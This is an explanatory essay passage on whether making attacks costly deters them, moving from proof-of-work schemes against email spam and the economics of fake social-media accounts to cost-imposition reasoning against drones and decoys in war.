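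Spammers can also hijack other people's computers to avoid paying for machines or electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked computers and a target of one spam message for every 100 legitimate ones. To meet that target, each computer could send only 250 emails a day, so each email would have to take 346 seconds.

The average honest computer sent about 60 emails a day, well below both limits, but some sent many more. Laurie and Clayton looked at about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

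| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers affected, by daily volume | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers affected, by busiest hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending mail, while a spammer's machines would run all day. The daily figure for bought computers also allows for spammers buying machines four times as fast as honest users'. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a scheme requiring work for every email was not viable.

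Others replied that the work need not be the same for everyone. CircleID, a website about the internet's infrastructure, describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine proof of work with senders' reputations, since a computer that suddenly starts sending mail is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring the work only for suspected spam. If a filter wrongly suspects 2% of legitimate mail, the average work for honest senders falls from 43 seconds per email to less than one. But a spammer who gets past the filter also avoids the work, so the scheme depends on the filter's accuracy.

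### What carries over to war

Most bot operators seek a profit. NATO StratCom COE, the center behind the social media experiments, judged that more than 90% of the engagement sold is for commercial purposes. Each fake account earns so little that a cost of a few cents per account can make the business unprofitable. A military attacker, by contrast, may need only one success and may value it at millions of dollars. If destroying a radar is worth $10 million to an army and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the army can justify spending up to $100,000 per attempt. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

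Political buyers of fake accounts also seem less sensitive to price. In the month before national elections, the price of a verified account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The Cambridge researchers think demand from influence campaigns caused the increase. If so, these buyers paid more because they needed the accounts by a certain date. States are harder to observe because they often use their own infrastructure.

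Raising the cost of attacks can limit an attacker even without deterring it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, an army with a fixed budget M can afford M/c attempts and expects Ms/c successes. Suppose it has $10 million for drones that cost $50,000 each and get through 20% of the time. It can send 200 and expect 40 to hit. If better detection forces it to spend another $50,000 disguising each drone to keep the same success rate, it can send only 100 and expect 20 hits. Each attack may still be worth its cost, but the defender suffers half as many. The same reasoning applies to resources that a state cannot quickly buy more of, such as skilled technicians.

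But a state's budget may not be fixed. If the government values the hits enough to double its spending, the number returns to 40. The attacker can also impose costs on the defender, as Russia does when the defender fires an expensive interceptor missile at one of its cheap foam decoys. In a long war, a defender with no more money than its opponent cannot afford many such exchanges.

Laurie and Clayton advise anyone considering proof of work to ask how much money opponents can spend and what they can steal. A spammer who hijacks a computer, for example, leaves its owner to pay for the calculations. Civilian disguises in war raise a similar problem. Disguising a military vehicle may cost an army little more than a coat of paint, while civilians who drive similar vehicles bear the risk.

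In war, making attacks expensive is most useful against attacks that are frequent and individually minor, such as supply runs and raids by cheap drones, because the defender gains from halving their number. Against a missile aimed at a city, the defender has to reduce the chance that any attempt succeeds, whatever it costs the attacker.
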